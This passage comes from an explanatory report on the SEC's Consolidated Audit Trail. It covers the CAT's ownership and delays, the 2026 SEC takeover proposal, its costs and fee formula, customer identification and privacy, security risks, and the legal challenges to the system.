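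The SEC itself now argues that decisions are slow because giving every exchange a vote has made disputes over cost and priorities hard to settle. The vote count gives this argument only limited support, because if three groups can carry any ordinary decision, the committee does not have to reconcile 27 separate interests. Concentrated votes make deadlock less likely, but they also make it more likely that a project will move at whatever pace suits the largest groups, so FINRA's complaint is about incentives.

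The events of 2017 are the best evidence that outsiders had little control over the committee. The SEC refused to grant a one-year delay, but the project was delayed anyway. It could have penalised the SROs, as Financial Planning noted at the time, but a penalty would not have produced a working database. Brokers might have pressed for faster progress, but they also wanted more time. However, a regulator would have had much the same trouble with a single owner whose contractor was late.

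The argument against joint ownership is weakest when the comparison is with a single owner. FINRA CAT worked for the same owners as Thesys, under the same voting rules, and had large brokers reporting sixteen months after the SROs chose it. After 25 months, Thesys had only the exchanges reporting. FINRA CAT had advantages, since FINRA knew from OATS how brokers report and some of the specifications already existed, but the contractor still seems to have made more difference in these years than the form of ownership. The owners did choose Thesys over FINRA, and then took two years to reverse the decision. It is fair to count that against joint ownership, but government agencies that own a project outright also hire the wrong contractor.

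Much of the rest of the delay had other causes, including the timetable. A week before the missed deadline, SIFMA (2017) wrote to Clayton asking him to give Thesys enough time to develop "robust technical specifications with industry input" and to test the software. Brokers cannot program their systems until they know what each field means, and the CAT has dozens of kinds of event. The SEC had written the deadlines into Rule 613 before anyone knew what the system would look like, and they left only ten months for all this work.

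Procurement was also slow, taking almost four years from the request for bids to the choice of Thesys, partly because the SROs could not make a final choice before the SEC had approved their plan. The scope the SEC wanted made the project harder too. It included quotes and orders for both options and shares, so the approved plan anticipated more than 58 billion records a day. A single owner would have faced the same scope.

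Disputes over personal data caused some of the delay at the end. The plan originally required the SROs to collect Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In March 2020 the SEC allowed them to use codes instead, which meant redesigning the part of the system that identifies customers. This work came in the last phase of broker reporting, so it probably delayed completion more than it delayed the order data.

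The SEC spent about 46 of the 170 months between the proposal and the July 2024 declaration writing the rule or reviewing the second plan. Joint ownership can explain those months only to the extent that a contract among nineteen parties takes longer to review. The SROs spent about 31 months drafting, and a single author would very likely have been quicker. The other 92 or so months came after approval and included the failure with Thesys, the pandemic, the redesign for privacy and work on requirements that stayed unfinished for a long time. Joint ownership probably delayed the project by a few years, but it would be rash to blame it for all fourteen. The SEC's own pace before 2017 gives little reason to think an SEC-run project would have been quick.

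### The SEC's proposal to take over

The SEC returned to the question of governance in its April 2026 concept release, asking whether the plan, the operating committee and the advisory committee should continue in their present form. It received hundreds of comments. Roland (2026) reports in *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* that by 11 August the SEC's chairman, Atkins, was saying the agency would rescind the 2012 rule and evaluate whether it had the resources to oversee the CAT itself.

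The SEC issued the formal proposal on 20 November 2026, as release 34-106950. It would rescind Rule 613 and adopt a new Rule 17a-26, under which SROs and brokers would report substantially the same information as now to the SEC or its designee. At present the SEC requires the SROs to run a plan, and the SROs require their members to report under it. Under the new rule, the SEC would impose the reporting duty directly, and the SROs would no longer have to develop or maintain anything together. Congress would pay for the system through the SEC's appropriation. Atkins said this would make the CAT "accountable in its governance and disciplined in its costs" (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026).

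SIFMA, FINRA, Nasdaq, Cboe, the exchange MEMX and the trading firm Citadel all supported funding from Congress in their comments on the concept release, according to Legis1. Citadel's securities business had already won a lawsuit against the previous funding plan. SIFMA later supported the November proposal as well, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). All of these organizations either pay for the CAT now or might have to, and would be glad for someone else to pay, so their agreement is limited evidence of their views on governance. Still, Nasdaq and Cboe, which had twelve votes between them in April, are ready to give up control, which suggests that those votes are worth less to them than the cost of the system.

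Yearly appropriations could also interrupt the CAT, which has to take in data every trading day, even when Congress fails to pass a budget. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, the SEC sent most of its staff home, while the SROs' contractor could keep working. Congress might also grant less than the CAT needs, and the SEC would then have to choose between the database and, say, its examiners. Atkins's remark in August about adequate resources suggests he was aware of this. Supporters of appropriations reply that a fixed budget would force the SEC to weigh what each requirement costs, which it had less reason to do while others paid.

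Access matters most to the exchanges, which would keep their legal duty to police their own markets but lose their say over the main tool for doing so. Since OATS ended, the CAT has been regulators' only source of order-level data across markets, so an exchange with poor access would have no comparable alternative. Nasdaq and Cboe have asked for equal access for all SROs. SIFMA's suggestion that FINRA CAT could keep operating the system makes their concern easier to understand. One SRO's subsidiary would then hold data that all the others depend on, and the others would no longer sit on a committee that supervises it.

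The American Securities Association, a trade group for regional brokers and a fierce critic of the CAT, has welcomed the proposal. Its president, Chris Iacovella, has called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposes Americans to hackers and warrantless government surveillance. This seems a strange reason to favour a database under direct government control, since hackers would find much the same data there and the government would hold it more directly. The association can partly answer this objection by pointing out that the SEC permanently ended the reporting of names and other directly identifying details earlier in 2026. Direct federal funding would also give Congress an easy way to shrink or close the database, which a critic may see as an advantage.

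The words "or its designee" leave open how much would change day to day. If the SEC kept FINRA CAT as its contractor, brokers might continue sending nearly identical files to the same computers, and the main change would be in who gives instructions and who pays. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. The SEC has not announced a date for a final rule, and the operating committee stays in charge until the SEC adopts one.

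## What the record costs and who pays

Much of the argument over who should run the CAT is about money. The SROs paid to build the database and must raise the money to run it every year. Brokers and exchanges also spend their own money preparing the reports, which doesn't appear in the CAT's accounts.

### Building, running and reporting

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost between $37.5 million and $65 million to build. The fullest accounts since then are in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026), the order of 16 March that approved the present fees. It puts the building cost from April 2019 to September 2025 at $58.6 million in 2016 dollars, which is within the expected range. But this total covers only the period after FINRA replaced Thesys, and it excludes $72.8 million for the system that Thesys built and the SROs abandoned.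 With that system included, the CAT cost about twice the SEC's highest estimate to build.

Running costs exceeded the estimate by even more. In its April 2026 concept release, the SEC compared recent budgets with its 2016 estimate of $55.8 million a year. The table adds two revisions to the 2025 budget, taken from comments on the March order.

| Estimate or budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| SEC estimate of yearly cost, 2016 | $55.8 million |
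| 2025 budget, as first approved | $248.8 million |
| 2025 budget, revised in May | about $228 million |
| 2025 budget, estimate by December | about $182 million |
| 2026 budget, as first approved | $156.4 million |

Adjusted for inflation, the first 2025 budget was more than three times the 2016 estimate, and the 2026 budget is still about twice that estimate. Little of the gap comes from the insurance and legal fees that were left out of the contractors' bids behind the estimate, since general and administrative costs have made up only 5% to 7% of running costs. Rented cloud computing has made up between two thirds and three quarters of running costs.

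The SEC compares five-year totals and finds that building and running the CAT from 2019 to 2023 cost $566 million in 2016 dollars, only 5% above the highest estimate. That figure excludes $32 million that the SROs could not charge to brokers, and brokers were not yet reporting for the first year and a half of the period. A single full year is a better measure of the overrun. In 2024, the most expensive year so far, running the CAT cost $168 million in 2016 dollars, while the highest estimate for the peak year was $110 million.

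Spending through the end of 2025 totaled $935 million in 2016 dollars, or roughly $1.2 billion at 2025 prices. Adding back the costs that the SROs had to bear alone brings the total to about $1.3 billion.

Firms' own reporting costs are much harder to establish. Citadel Securities, a large market maker, and SIFMA asked the SEC to survey firms again. The SEC declined for its March order because the fees it was approving would not change what firms spend on reporting. Citadel says brokers already bear nearly all CAT-related costs, at a much higher rate than the SEC estimated in 2016. Citadel has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since each broker has to adapt its software to the specifications and fix its own errors.

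The CAT was also supposed to save firms money by replacing older systems. OATS has been retired, but the SEC still uses blue sheets. It made 5,109 blue-sheet requests in 2024, up from 3,722 in 2014, and the 2024 requests produced more than 200,000 letters to brokers. The SEC expects the number of requests to rise again now that the CAT no longer holds customers' names. Brokers have automated much of the replying, so each request probably costs them less than before, but the SEC accepts that any savings are unlikely to cover the cost of reporting to the CAT.

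### Thousands of quotes for each trade

The 2016 plan projected 58 billion records a day, which comes to about 14.6 trillion a year. According to the SEC, the CAT took in 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. In the last quarter of 2025 it received an average of 704 billion records a day, twelve times the plan's figure.

Most of these records are quotes from options market makers. One company's shares may have hundreds of options, each with its own price and expiry date. When the share price moves by a cent, a market maker's software may recalculate the value of every option and send new quotes to several exchanges. With 500 options and ten exchanges, that would mean 5,000 new quotes and 5,000 cancellations before anyone traded. The median daily number of options quotes on the public price feed rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in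 March 2025.

Trading grew far more slowly. On an average day in the first half of 2025, the CAT received about 362 billion options quotes from market makers, roughly 3,000 for each of the approximately 120 million contracts traded.

FINRA CAT has to receive, check and store a quote whether or not it leads to a trade. In the second half of 2025, storage made up 34% of the CAT's costs, linking order histories 29% and other data processing 25%. But the fees depend on the number of shares or contracts traded, so a quote that never trades adds costs but brings in no fees. The same mismatch exists in shares, where, according to the SEC, 469 firms that trade for their own accounts or make markets entered 99.5% of orders in 2024 but accounted for less than 45% of the volume.

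The cost depends on more than volume. Between 2021 and 2025 the number of records nearly tripled while running costs rose by 14% after inflation, so the cost per record fell by more than half. Citadel argues that volume cannot excuse the earlier overruns, because the budget began to fall once the SEC relaxed its requirements, even though trading was at record levels. The SEC replies that costs and trading volumes rose together between 2021 and 2024. Both can be right, because volume determines how many records arrive, but the SEC and the SROs decide how long to keep them and how much to process each one. For years they treated a market maker's fleeting quotes much like customers' orders.

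### Savings and lost evidence

The savings approved in December 2024 came from changing how FINRA CAT handled options market makers' quotes. It stopped linking them, moved them to a smaller store, and made them available only through tools that require programming. The SROs expected to save $21 million a year. In 2016 dollars, total costs fell by $26 million between 2024 and 2025, compared with a predicted $16 million, though another round of savings late in the year may have contributed.

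Regulators gave up fairly little in exchange. Most of these quotes have only two events, the quote and its cancellation, so there is little to link. But about a fifth of options trades involve a market maker's quote. An investigator who suspects that a dealer posted quotes it never meant to honour still has the records, but now has to write the program that joins them to the trades.

The SEC's order of September 2025 was expected to save between $34 million and $47 million a year in cloud costs. The slower links and looser treatment of late records mainly delay regulators' work. But the order also let the SROs delete options market makers' quotes after one year, and that loss is permanent. If a complaint about manipulated options prices arrived eighteen months after the trades, the trades would still be in the CAT, but the quotes that surrounded them might not be. The investigator would then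 have to ask each exchange what it had kept, which is a partial return to the old request-and-response system, though a small one.

The removal of customers' names and other details was approved in January 2026. The SROs expect it to save $7 million to $9 million in its first year, after a one-time cost of about $5 million. On 27 March, the SEC (2026) approved further cost-saving changes, under which regulators get some of their data a day later than before.

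CAT LLC, the company through which the SROs own the database, now budgets less for computing. In December 2025, its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) allowed $25.8 million for cloud services in the first quarter. The revised *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) lowered that to $21.4 million and set aside $18.7 million for the second quarter. The measures the SEC approved in March cannot explain the whole fall, because the first quarter was almost over by then.

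The SEC calculated that, without the cost-saving measures taken since 2024, the CAT would have cost $204 million in 2026, in 2016 dollars, instead of $117 million or $118 million. The $204 million is a rough estimate, because the SEC assumed that costs would have kept growing by 8.5% a year, as they did between 2021 and 2024. Still, costs fell by 15% in 2025 while trading and message traffic both grew by more than a fifth, and it is hard to see what else but those measures could have caused the drop.

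### How the fee works

The SROs paid for the CAT with interest-free loans until the 2023 funding model let them charge brokers. After the court rejected that model, the SEC approved a nearly identical one in March 2026. It splits the CAT cost assigned to each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and an SRO, which is the exchange where the trade took place or, for trades off an exchange, FINRA.

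The model measures trades in "executed equivalent shares". One share of a listed company counts as one, while an option on 100 shares counts as 100. Over-the-counter shares often cost very little, so each counts as only a hundredth of a share, as *Exchange Slaps Industry With $39 Million CAT Bill* explains. The calculation is then:

fee rate = costs to be recovered ÷ expected number of equivalent shares

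each party's fee = equivalent shares in the trade × fee rate ÷ 3

The SROs set out to recover $15,149,648 for May to December 2026. *Miami Exchange Chips in Tiny Fees for National Audit Trail Funding* gives the fee rate before dividing by three as about $0.0000038, which implies that the SROs expected nearly four trillion equivalent shares to trade. A third of that rate is about $0.0000013. The fee published in a filing by FINRA (2026) is $0.000001 per equivalent share.

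Suppose a pension fund buys one million shares of a listed company from a single seller on an exchange, at $50 each, for a total of $50 million. The buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange each owe $1 toward the CAT's current costs.

The two brokers also owe $2 each toward older costs that the SROs had covered with loans. Brokers' total share of those costs is $212 million, and they had already received bills for $173 million of it. A separate charge of $0.000002 per equivalent share collects the remaining $39 million, according to a filing by MIAX (2026). The SROs settle their own third of these costs by cancelling loans they made to CAT LLC, so the trade brings in $7 in total.

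A trade in 10,000 ordinary options contracts would cost the same, since it also counts as one million equivalent shares. In the first half of 2025, the fee for current costs was $0.000022 per equivalent share, so each party would have owed $22 for the trade.

These amounts are tiny compared with the other costs of trading. The SEC estimates that investors in the most heavily traded shares pay dealers an average of $0.0066 a share through the gap between buying and selling prices, or $6,600 on a million shares. It calculates that this is at least 400 times the CAT fees it examined. The SEC seems to have divided those fees by three even though the published rates were already one party's share, but the ratio is still well over 100 after correcting for this.

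The split into thirds determines who is billed, but others may end up paying. Brokers can pass their fees on to customers. The SROs cannot create a new fee to pass on their third, but they can ask the SEC to let them raise other fees. If FINRA recovered its whole share from its members, brokers would bear about 79% of the cost. If every exchange also did this, brokers would bear all of it. The SEC expects much of the cost to reach investors, mostly those who trade the most.

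### A reserve twice the permitted size

The SROs set the fee in advance, so they collect too much if trading exceeds their forecast or costs come in below budget. Both happened in 2024 and 2025. The funding model provided for a reserve of up to 25% of the annual budget, or about $62 million under the first 2025 budget. In July 2025 CAT LLC cut the fee from $0.000022 to $0.000009, but it still began 2026 with a reserve of about $120 million.

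By then the court's ruling had taken effect and CAT LLC had stopped sending bills. It ran the database on the reserve and expected the money to last until August 2026. SIFMA wanted the reserve frozen and held for the firms that had paid into it. Citadel petitioned the SEC to make CAT LLC return it. Under the plan, a surplus should "offset future fees". They argued that there was nothing to offset because no lawful fees were in force, and that brokers were in effect still paying under a model that a court had struck down.

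CAT LLC answered that the original 2016 plan, which the ruling had left in place, allowed a reserve for the prudent operation of the company. It also warned that no SRO has to lend it money, so a frozen reserve might have shut the CAT down.

The SEC sided with CAT LLC and saw no need for refunds. It read the 25% limit as restricting what CAT LLC may plan to collect, so CAT LLC may hold more if its forecast turns out wrong, as long as the extra money lowers later fees. The limit is therefore weaker than brokers had supposed. Still, brokers seem to be getting much of the money back. CAT LLC planned no fee income in its first budget for 2026, and in its revised budget it planned only $10.1 million from brokers and $5.0 million from the SROs, a small part of the year's costs. But lower fees repay brokers according to how much they trade now, so a firm that traded heavily in early 2025 and has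 since cut back will recover less than it overpaid.

The March 2026 order also bars the SROs from billing brokers for current or past costs after 31 March 2028. Unless the SEC acts before then, the SROs will have to cover the whole cost themselves or find another source of funding. The SEC considered it too early for a permanent model because it was still reviewing what the CAT should do and who should pay for it, and FINRA and Cboe had both suggested a temporary one. The SEC acknowledged that firms may not invest in cheaper reporting if the fees are about to end.

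### Charging for messages, trades or neither

A fee on messages would charge firms for much of the data in the database. The 2016 plan would have charged brokers this way, but in tiers, with every firm in a tier paying the same amount. A firm in the middle of its tier could have sent millions more quotes without paying more, and firms in the top tier, which send the most, would have had no reason to cut back. A charge per message would avoid this problem, but it would fall hardest on market makers, whose constant quotes let other people trade at once. The SEC worries that market makers would quote less, especially in securities that few people trade.

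Message counts are also an imperfect measure of cost. Options produced 86% of messages in the second quarter of 2025, but the stock market produced about 99.5% of the links that FINRA CAT processed that November, and linking costs nearly as much as storage. A fair message fee would have to be higher for a complicated stock order than for a simple options quote, and somebody would have to keep adjusting the difference as the software improved.

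Charging for trades is easier. Firms know the rate beforehand and can check their own bills, and CAT LLC says brokers paid 99% of their fees on time under the earlier version. But firms don't pay less for sending fewer quotes. They also pay ten times as much for a trade of 1,000 shares as for one of 100, though the larger trade is unlikely to put ten times the burden on the CAT. Citadel complains that the ten largest payers would bear half of the brokers' fees, and that small investors pay too much because they often buy shares priced below a dollar, so even a small investment can involve many shares. The complaint about the ten largest payers is weaker than it sounds, because the firms that trade most for their own accounts also send most of the orders.

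Johnson (2025), a lawyer writing for FINRA, told the SEC that CAT LLC had filed the funding model again over FINRA's objections. FINRA has to pay the SRO's third on every off-exchange trade, and these trades make up almost 40% of the volume, yet it has only one vote on how the money is spent. The SEC sees some reason to charge FINRA heavily, since it expects FINRA to use the CAT more than any other regulator, but agrees that FINRA may have little power to keep costs down.

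Many critics, including the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation in its comments on the concept release, blame the funding model for the overruns because brokers have no vote. The history only partly supports this argument. From 2021 to 2023 the SROs covered all the bills with their own loans, and running costs still rose by 18% after inflation. The SROs may have tolerated the increase because they expected to recover much of the money from brokers. Or they may have had little control over it, because the SEC set the requirements and the volume of quotes depended on the market.

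The Committee wants Congress to pay for the CAT through the SEC's budget. SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* calls for the same, and the SEC has since proposed it. Taxpayers might not pay much of the bill. Under Section 31 of the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC recovers its yearly appropriation through a fee on sales of securities, which exchanges and FINRA pay and generally pass on. Unless Congress changed that arrangement, money for the CAT would probably still come from trading. The fee would depend on the dollar value of a sale instead of the number of shares, which would address Citadel's complaint about low-priced stocks. Market makers would still pay nothing extra for submitting more quotes.

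## Customer identity, privacy and data security

The SEC removed customers' names from the CAT mainly for privacy and security, after years of argument over how much regulators need to know about the people who place orders. Removing the names saves only a few million dollars a year.

An investigator often needs to know that two orders came from the same person, even before knowing who that person is. Someone manipulating a share price can split the scheme across accounts at several brokers, so that each broker sees only a part that looks innocent. Lifecycle linkage does not connect these orders, because it only joins the steps of a single order.

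The 2016 plan required brokers to report each customer's name, address, date of birth, account number and role in the account, such as joint holder or trustee. Brokers would also report the customer's Social Security number, a nine-digit government number that American banks and employers use to identify people. The CAT would store these details in a separate database from the orders, and regulators would need separate permission to search it.

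### From a Social Security number to a code

The CAT Customer ID (CCID) lets regulators connect a person's accounts without storing the Social Security number. The SROs developed it with SEC staff and security experts from SIFMA's member firms. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), issued on 13 January, made it a permanent part of the plan. It works like this:

1. The broker gives each trading account a Firm Designated ID (FDID), which generally cannot be the account number, and reports it with the customer's orders.
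2. The broker's software applies a hash function to the Social Security number. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, but nobody can run the calculation backwards. The result is called a Transformed Identifier (TID).
3. The broker sends the TID to an isolated part of the CAT, the CCID Subsystem, separately from everything else it reports.
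4. The subsystem checks whether it already has that TID. If it does, it uses the existing CCID, and if not, it creates one.
5. FINRA CAT matches CCIDs to FDIDs every day and adds the CCID to the order records.

Brokers never learn the CCID or send the CAT a Social Security number. A regulator who already has a person's Social Security number can enter it in a search tool to get the CCID. Companies' CCIDs are derived from Employer Identification Numbers, and foreign customers' CCIDs can be derived from certain foreign identifiers, according to a CAT LLC letter that the SEC received in February 2026.

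The hash offers limited protection because there are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers. The Financial Information Forum (FIF), a trade group for brokers, exchanges and their technology suppliers, points out that an attacker could hash them all and look up any TID in the resulting table. An ordinary computer could build that table in minutes. The SEC notes that FINRA CAT can "trivially" work out the TIDs of all valid Social Security numbers, which is useful for checking what brokers send.

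Protection therefore depends mainly on keeping the subsystem isolated. To find out what a named person had traded, a thief would need the subsystem's contents, the order database, and another source that connects Social Security numbers to names. Only a small, pre-approved group of FINRA CAT staff can enter the subsystem, and only temporarily, to fix operational problems.

FIF asked CAT LLC to stop keeping TIDs in their present form. CAT LLC replied that without them the subsystem could not recognise a returning customer and would issue a new CCID every time. The subsystem therefore has to store something for comparison, but a value calculated with a secret key would also work, and an outsider without the key could not build the table. The SEC approved the existing method and left possible improvements to its wider review of the CAT.

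A thief with only the order database might still identify some people. Company executives, for example, must publicly disclose their trades in their own company's shares, with dates, prices and quantities. Matching one of these trades to the database could be enough to find an executive's CCID, which the thief could then use to find the executive's other trades.

### A trader with two brokers

Suppose Ruth Cole has accounts at Broker A and Broker B. Through Broker A she offers 2,000 shares of XYZ at $20.05, a little above the current price. Ten seconds later, through Broker B, she places orders to buy 60,000 shares just below the current price. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids. Her 2,000 shares sell at $20.05, and she cancels the buy orders. This is spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. Each broker sees only the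 orders placed through it, and those look ordinary.

The identifiers in this table are invented:

| | Broker A | Broker B |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security number on file | 987-65-4321 | 987-65-4321 |
| FDID reported with the orders | A-4471 | QX09 |
| TID sent to the subsystem | 5e8f…c2 | 5e8f…c2 |
| CCID added centrally | 70318 | 70318 |

The FDIDs are unrelated, but the TIDs match, so both sets of orders get the same CCID. A surveillance program that sorts orders by CCID can then find the sale and the cancelled purchases in one customer's history. The investigator knows that one person did both and can get the name by asking either broker which customer its FDID refers to.

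Suppose Broker B swaps two digits of Cole's number in its file. The hash is then completely different, Cole gets a second CCID, and her scheme again looks like the activity of two unrelated people. The SEC cites swapped digits as an example of an error that FINRA CAT's automatic checks would generally miss. When the CAT held names and birth years, an investigator could have searched for Ruth Cole and found both CCIDs.

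The SEC believes such errors are rare for Americans and for companies, because its staff do not routinely find them. That is fairly weak evidence, since a full search would be too complicated and expensive, and the January order removes the details that made spot checks possible. The opposite error, assigning one CCID to two people, would mix an innocent customer's trades with a suspect's.

Foreign customers are a bigger problem. If a customer shows one broker a passport and another a permanent resident card, the two numbers produce two CCIDs. FINRA CAT can't check foreign numbers against a known list because there are too many kinds. Brokers have instructions on which number to use, and foreign accounts carry a flag, so investigators can at least tell which accounts are more likely to have this problem.

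### What the CAT stopped collecting

The SEC gave up the customer details in three steps:

| Date | Details brokers no longer had to report | Customers covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Social Security and similar taxpayer numbers, full birth dates, account numbers | Individuals |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses, birth years | US individuals |
| January 2026 | Names, addresses, birth years, Employer Identification Numbers | Everyone, including foreigners and companies |

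The February 2025 relief came less than a month after FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, publicly called for the CAT to stop collecting retail investors' personal information. The relief was optional, and many brokers kept reporting the details. By September, about 12% of customer records contained dummy values. The database still held a great deal of personal information, but regulators could no longer be sure which records were current.

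The January 2026 order removed the option along with the data fields. The SEC argued that criminals had become more sophisticated and that regulators could get names from brokers fairly efficiently. It dropped Employer Identification Numbers partly because they have nine digits, like Social Security numbers, so a broker could mistakenly enter a Social Security number in that field in plain text.

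Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposed the change. It said that identifying customers was one of the CAT's fundamental purposes, and that removing their details would do little to protect them because criminals could steal the same information from banks and brokers. The SEC answered that the SROs could at least remove the risk under their control. This answer has some merit, since a single store of everybody's details is a more attractive target than any one broker.

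The order also covers details the CAT had already stored. CAT LLC expected to hide them from regulators after about three months and to reject new ones after six months or more. It expected to delete the stored details after about 9 to 12 months, once the remaining data had been transferred and checked, and to need another two or three months to remove the old data permanently. On that timetable, some of the old details could still exist at the end of 2026. The plan also lets FINRA CAT make the details "inaccessible to regulatory users" instead of deleting them, which would stop officials from looking at them but might not protect them from hackers.

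None of this eliminated the CCID. Under further cost-saving changes the SEC approved in March 2026, regulators get a simple table matching CCIDs to FDIDs, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs*.

### What investigators must now request

An investigator who has found suspicious orders can still see every account with the same CCID, but has to ask a broker, usually through blue sheets, for the customer's name, address or year of birth. Brokers may take up to ten business days to reply, whereas the old customer database generally returned results within minutes. Regulators can ask for a faster reply, but brokers do not have to give one.

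The SROs say the difference would rarely matter. The SEC mostly agrees, since an insider trading case that lasts many months can usually accommodate a two-week delay. It expects more difficulty when regulators reconstruct a market event, because studying one security on one day could take hundreds of requests. Companies' details matter most for this work. By dollar value, legal entities accounted for 89% of share trading and 76% of options trading in the second quarter of 2025. The SEC also accepts that losing foreign customers' details could delay "swift and covert actions" to protect the markets.

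It is harder to start with a person's name and find their trades. Suppose a member of the public reports that Ruth Cole traded on inside information. An investigator can no longer search the CAT for her name, and may not know which brokers she uses. The investigator can still search with her Social Security number, but without it might have to write to a large number of brokers, most of which have no record of her. The SEC thinks this will sometimes be impractical. For a listed company, the investigator can search with the Employer Identification Number from its public filings.

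The blue sheets were not designed for use with the CAT and contain neither FDIDs nor CCIDs, so a regulator has to work out which reply belongs to which CAT record. The New York Stock Exchange's group says it avoids this by using the CCID to find the right broker and then giving that broker the broker's own code for the account.

Blue sheets also raise a privacy problem. FIF told the SEC that one reply can contain "tens or hundreds of thousands of plaintext SSNs", and the reply links them to specific trades. When the CAT held both customers' details and their orders, it kept them separate. By removing names from the CAT, the SEC has made regulators more dependent on blue sheets, which may protect customers' details less well.

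FIF and SIFMA want a new request-and-response system in which a regulator would submit an FDID and get back the customer's details. FIF would have FINRA run it, while SIFMA suggests sending encrypted replies through the CAT's operator. In its April 2026 concept release, the SEC asked whether brokers could automate their replies. Automation would save time, but more of it would also bring regulators closer to having ready access to every customer's name again.

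### The damage a breach could do

A successful attack on the CAT could expose far more data than a theft from any single firm. A criminal with a customer's name, address and year of birth could impersonate the customer or the broker. Professional traders also need to keep their orders secret. An investment fund may spend weeks building a large position through small orders so that nobody notices, but those orders all carry the same CCID. A competitor who obtained them could study the fund's methods and perhaps trade ahead of it.

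Removing names greatly reduces the danger of impersonation, but it protects the fund much less because the fund's orders and CCID stay in the database. The March 2026 changes help a little by allowing the SROs to delete all data older than three years.

The SEC's main answer is that the plan already imposes strict security. It requires encryption, secure connections, multi-factor login, continuous monitoring and regular attempts by outside specialists to break in. But regulators can also download data to their own systems, where the plan requires each SRO's security only to be "comparable" to the CAT's. The SEC has asked whether security across those systems should be uniform, and whether to require "zero trust" security, which treats every request for access as a possible attack, even from inside the network.

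In January 2026 the SEC wrote that no breaches of the CAT "are known to have occurred", which leaves open the possibility of undetected ones. In September 2017 the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into EDGAR, its system for company filings, in 2016 and might have traded on what they found. EDGAR is a separate system with a different operator, so the intrusion is weak evidence about FINRA CAT's security. But it shows that hackers can steal valuable market information from the SEC, and that the public may not hear of it for about a year.

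### Watching people who are not under suspicion

Some critics would object to the CAT even if nobody could hack it. SIFMA's members argue that once a regulator learns who is behind a CCID, it can follow that investor's trading across all brokers, in theory forever, without any evidence of wrongdoing. A regulator that asked for the name because of one suspicious trade could then look through the rest of the investor's trading.

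Removing names from the database does little to answer this objection. A CCID follows one person across every account, and investigators value it because it singles that person out. A broker can then supply the name in a single reply. The New York Stock Exchange's group therefore went too far when it told the SEC that CCIDs pose no privacy risk because they contain no personal information.

The better reply is that regulators can detect some misconduct only by comparing people who are not yet under suspicion. Neither of Ruth Cole's brokers had a reason to report her. If regulators had needed evidence against her before connecting her accounts, they would probably never have found any.

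Data Boiler Technologies, a firm that opposed the January order, proposes a compromise in which regulators could not use the CAT for market surveillance until public price data or other analysis had shown something irregular. In Cole's case, the public feed would have shown a burst of buying interest that vanished, so the rule might have given an investigator access. But orders vanish all day for innocent reasons, and a regulator would have to decide which cases were odd enough to justify access. The rule would also restrict only when regulators may look at the data. The CAT would still have to collect everyone's orders beforehand, which is the main complaint of critics who object to the collection itself.

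The SEC points out that the plan allows regulators to use the data only for regulatory purposes and requires logs of their searches. SIFMA is concerned about what regulators could do, and does not accuse them of having done it. The SEC asked in its concept release whether order data raises civil liberties concerns even without names, and whether it matters that a regulator must make a specific request to identify someone. Having to make a request slows regulators somewhat and leaves a record, but brokers must answer it and no judge reviews it first. The constitutional question is before the courts.

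The November 2026 proposal does little to settle the matter, because it would remove the SRO-owned company that now separates the government from the record.

### How many people can look

An insider with a valid login can reach CAT data without breaking in. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that the system must be able to serve at least 3,000 users at once, including SEC and SRO staff, FINRA CAT's employees and outside contractors. The American Securities Association argues that a breach is inevitable with thousands of users, and it wants the SEC to abolish individual customer codes.

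The association's best evidence is a leak that the SEC's inspector general described in a report released in July 2026. An SEC employee, since retired, opened the enforcement division's case files from home more than once, without authorization or a work reason. She let her adult son look at them while she left the room, and told investigators she wanted to show him that the agency had a live case. He posted a screenshot on the social network X on 10 May 2025. He also sent other people pictures of her SEC laptop, and one showed the contact details of an employee working on the case. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges.

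The leaked files were in a database separate from the CAT. The leak is still relevant to the association's argument, because encryption and passwords do not stop an employee with authorized access from sharing what they see.

The figure of 3,000 is the number of people the system must be able to handle at once. It does not show how many people have access or what each of them may see. The plan requires access to depend on a person's role, and access to the old customer database needed separate approval. The public cannot easily judge how well these controls work, and the SEC has asked whether it should publish the number of users and their reasons for using the data.

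The SEC has also asked how to stop a "bad actor" at the SEC or an SRO from targeting someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". The competitive motive is specific to this system because the exchanges that own the CAT compete for orders, and their regulatory staff can see orders that went to rivals. Rule 613 forbids commercial use of other firms' data, and the plan requires barriers between staff who may see the data and staff who may not.

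Logs help enforce these rules only if somebody reads them. A search for one customer's trades looks much the same whether an employee is conducting an investigation or acting on a grudge, so a reviewer would need to compare the search with the employee's assigned cases. The SEC has asked whether artificial intelligence could help detect misuse in the logs, and what audits would show that regulators had used the data properly.

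## Whether the government may require the record

Opponents of the CAT have sued the SEC twice over its fees and once over the database itself. They argue that Congress never authorized the system, that the SEC may not make brokers pay for it the way it has, and that gathering everyone's trades violates the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. A case about another market system bears on whether the SEC could give brokers a vote on how the SROs run the CAT. These issues are legally separate, so a court could strike down the fee and still uphold the database.

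### What Congress authorized

No statute mentions the CAT, so the SEC relies on broader powers in the Securities Exchange Act. Under Section 11A, which Congress added in 1975, the SEC must help establish a "national market system" and may require the SROs to act jointly in planning, developing, operating or regulating it. Under Section 17, exchanges and brokers must keep the records and make the reports that the SEC prescribes by rule to protect investors or serve the public interest. Section 17 is the natural basis for making firms report their orders, while Section 11A is the natural basis for making the SROs build a database together.

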